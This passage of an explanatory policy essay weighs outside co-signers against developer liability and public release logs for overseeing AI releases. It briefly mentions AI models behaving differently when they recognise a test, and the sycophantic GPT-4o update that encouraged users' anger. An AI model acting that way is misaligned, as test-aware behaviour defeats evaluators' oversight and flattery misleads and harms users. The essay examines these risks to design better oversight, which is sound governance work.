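| Secret variant for chosen users | No | Rarely | Usually | Users' devices check for co-signatures |
| Poor judgment about a launch | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | At least two witnesses find the problem and refuse |
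| Weak safeguards | No | Sometimes | Often | Witnesses attack the safeguards themselves |
| Different behavior during tests | No | No | Sometimes | The model can't recognize every test |
| Harm before release or from internal use | No | No | No | Needs controls on testing and internal use |
| Stolen weights | No | No | No | Needs secure storage and limits on access |
| Later changes to published weights | No | No | No | Witnesses must anticipate them before publication |
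| Developers outside the scheme | No | No | No | Needs a wider law or agreement |

### New problems that witnesses would cause

Any two of the five witnesses can block a release, and a government might be able to influence two. A national agency could refuse to sign because a minister dislikes the developer, and an auditor that depends on government contracts might refuse too. The written reasons and appeals in the Model M design would expose a refusal with no evidence behind it. But the appeals panel doesn't decide how much risk is acceptable, so a witness could exaggerate a real but minor danger and still win the appeal.

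The opposite problem is that witnesses might approve a bad release together. Bribery would work only if four of them accepted, but they could also become too accommodating over time. METR openly acknowledges this pressure. It depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and during its Hugging Face investigation its staff worried that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. METR says this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. It also used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A legal right of access would make it easier for a witness to criticize a developer without losing access.

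Witnesses could also delay urgent repairs. On Sunday, two days after completing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours.

The rules for Model M would have allowed an immediate return to an approved version. The Sunday change might have needed approval from two witnesses late on a weekend, because it altered the model's manner instead of only blocking more requests. If they had replied on Monday evening, users would have had the worse behavior for most of another day, and a security flaw could do far more damage in that time. Keeping a rota of witnesses on call or approving a few emergency prompts in advance would reduce the delay.

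Finally, each signer may take less care because others are checking too. Suppose a developer working alone would mistakenly approve 10 percent of flawed models, but approves 40 percent when it knows witnesses will check its work. In the Model M example, a 4-of-5 group with independent errors passes 3.1 percent of flawed models. If the developer's mistakes are also independent of the witnesses', about 1.2 percent get past both (0.4 × 0.031), which is still far below 10 percent. But if the witnesses share the blind spot from that example, they pass 20.1 percent, and about 8 percent get past both, not much less than the developer would approve alone.

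### The case for liability instead

Some of these problems would not arise if the developer alone decided when to release a model and had to pay for any harm. The developer usually knows the model best and can repair it fastest. It could hire any outside testers it found useful without giving them a veto. Nobody could blame a witness for the decision, and the developer could also be sued for harm that happens before release.

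California is testing part of this idea. In November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. According to Boone, Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and said it has strengthened its own safeguards since the attack.

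Liability can also reach individual executives. In June, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harms from ChatGPT, and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. The legal grounds include negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, and strict liability, which can apply even to a careful company (PPC Land, 2026). An executive who could lose their own money might examine a release more closely than one of five officers who share the decision.

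A developer can't pay for harm that exceeds everything it owns. Suppose a company worth $900 billion could earn $2 billion from a release that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the release would be a net loss for society. But the company can lose at most $900 billion, so its expected loss is only $900 million, and it would still expect to profit from the release. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, though an insurer might not be able to cover $5 trillion either.

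Courts are also slow, and victims may struggle to prove which model caused the harm or what the developer knew. Signed manifests and test reports would give victims better evidence, so liability and co-signing could work together. The law would need to state that witnesses' approval does not excuse a careless developer. If people could sue witnesses for approving a dangerous model, the law would also need to let them challenge needless refusals. Otherwise, refusing would always be the safer choice for a witness.

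### The case for a public log without a veto

Developers could instead log every release publicly and let outsiders examine it afterward, as Hof and Carle propose for Linux software. Their system adds no work for the software's maintainers. With this approach, nobody could block an AI release for political reasons, and an urgent fix could go out as soon as the developer had logged it.

A log linking each test result to a hash of the model tested would have shown that Maverick's leaderboard score belonged to a different version of the model. If Grok's servers had attested to their system prompt, outsiders could have seen the altered instructions instead of inferring them from Grok's answers. A log would also discourage secret variants if users' devices refused to connect to unlogged software.

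A log is less useful when the developer is not hiding anything. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it thought users would like it. A log entry would have shown that the weights had changed, but not that the model had begun to encourage people's anger. Users soon noticed that problem, but they might not report a model that had become better at helping them attack computers. Outside investigators also need time. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation of an incident like July's could take weeks or months.

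If a hosted model's likely faults are minor, logging and a quick way to withdraw it may be enough. Most updates to a chatbot's tone probably fit this description, and requiring four outside signatures for each would take more effort than it was worth. The case for a veto is much stronger when a mistake could cause severe harm before anyone notices, or when the developer plans to publish the weights.
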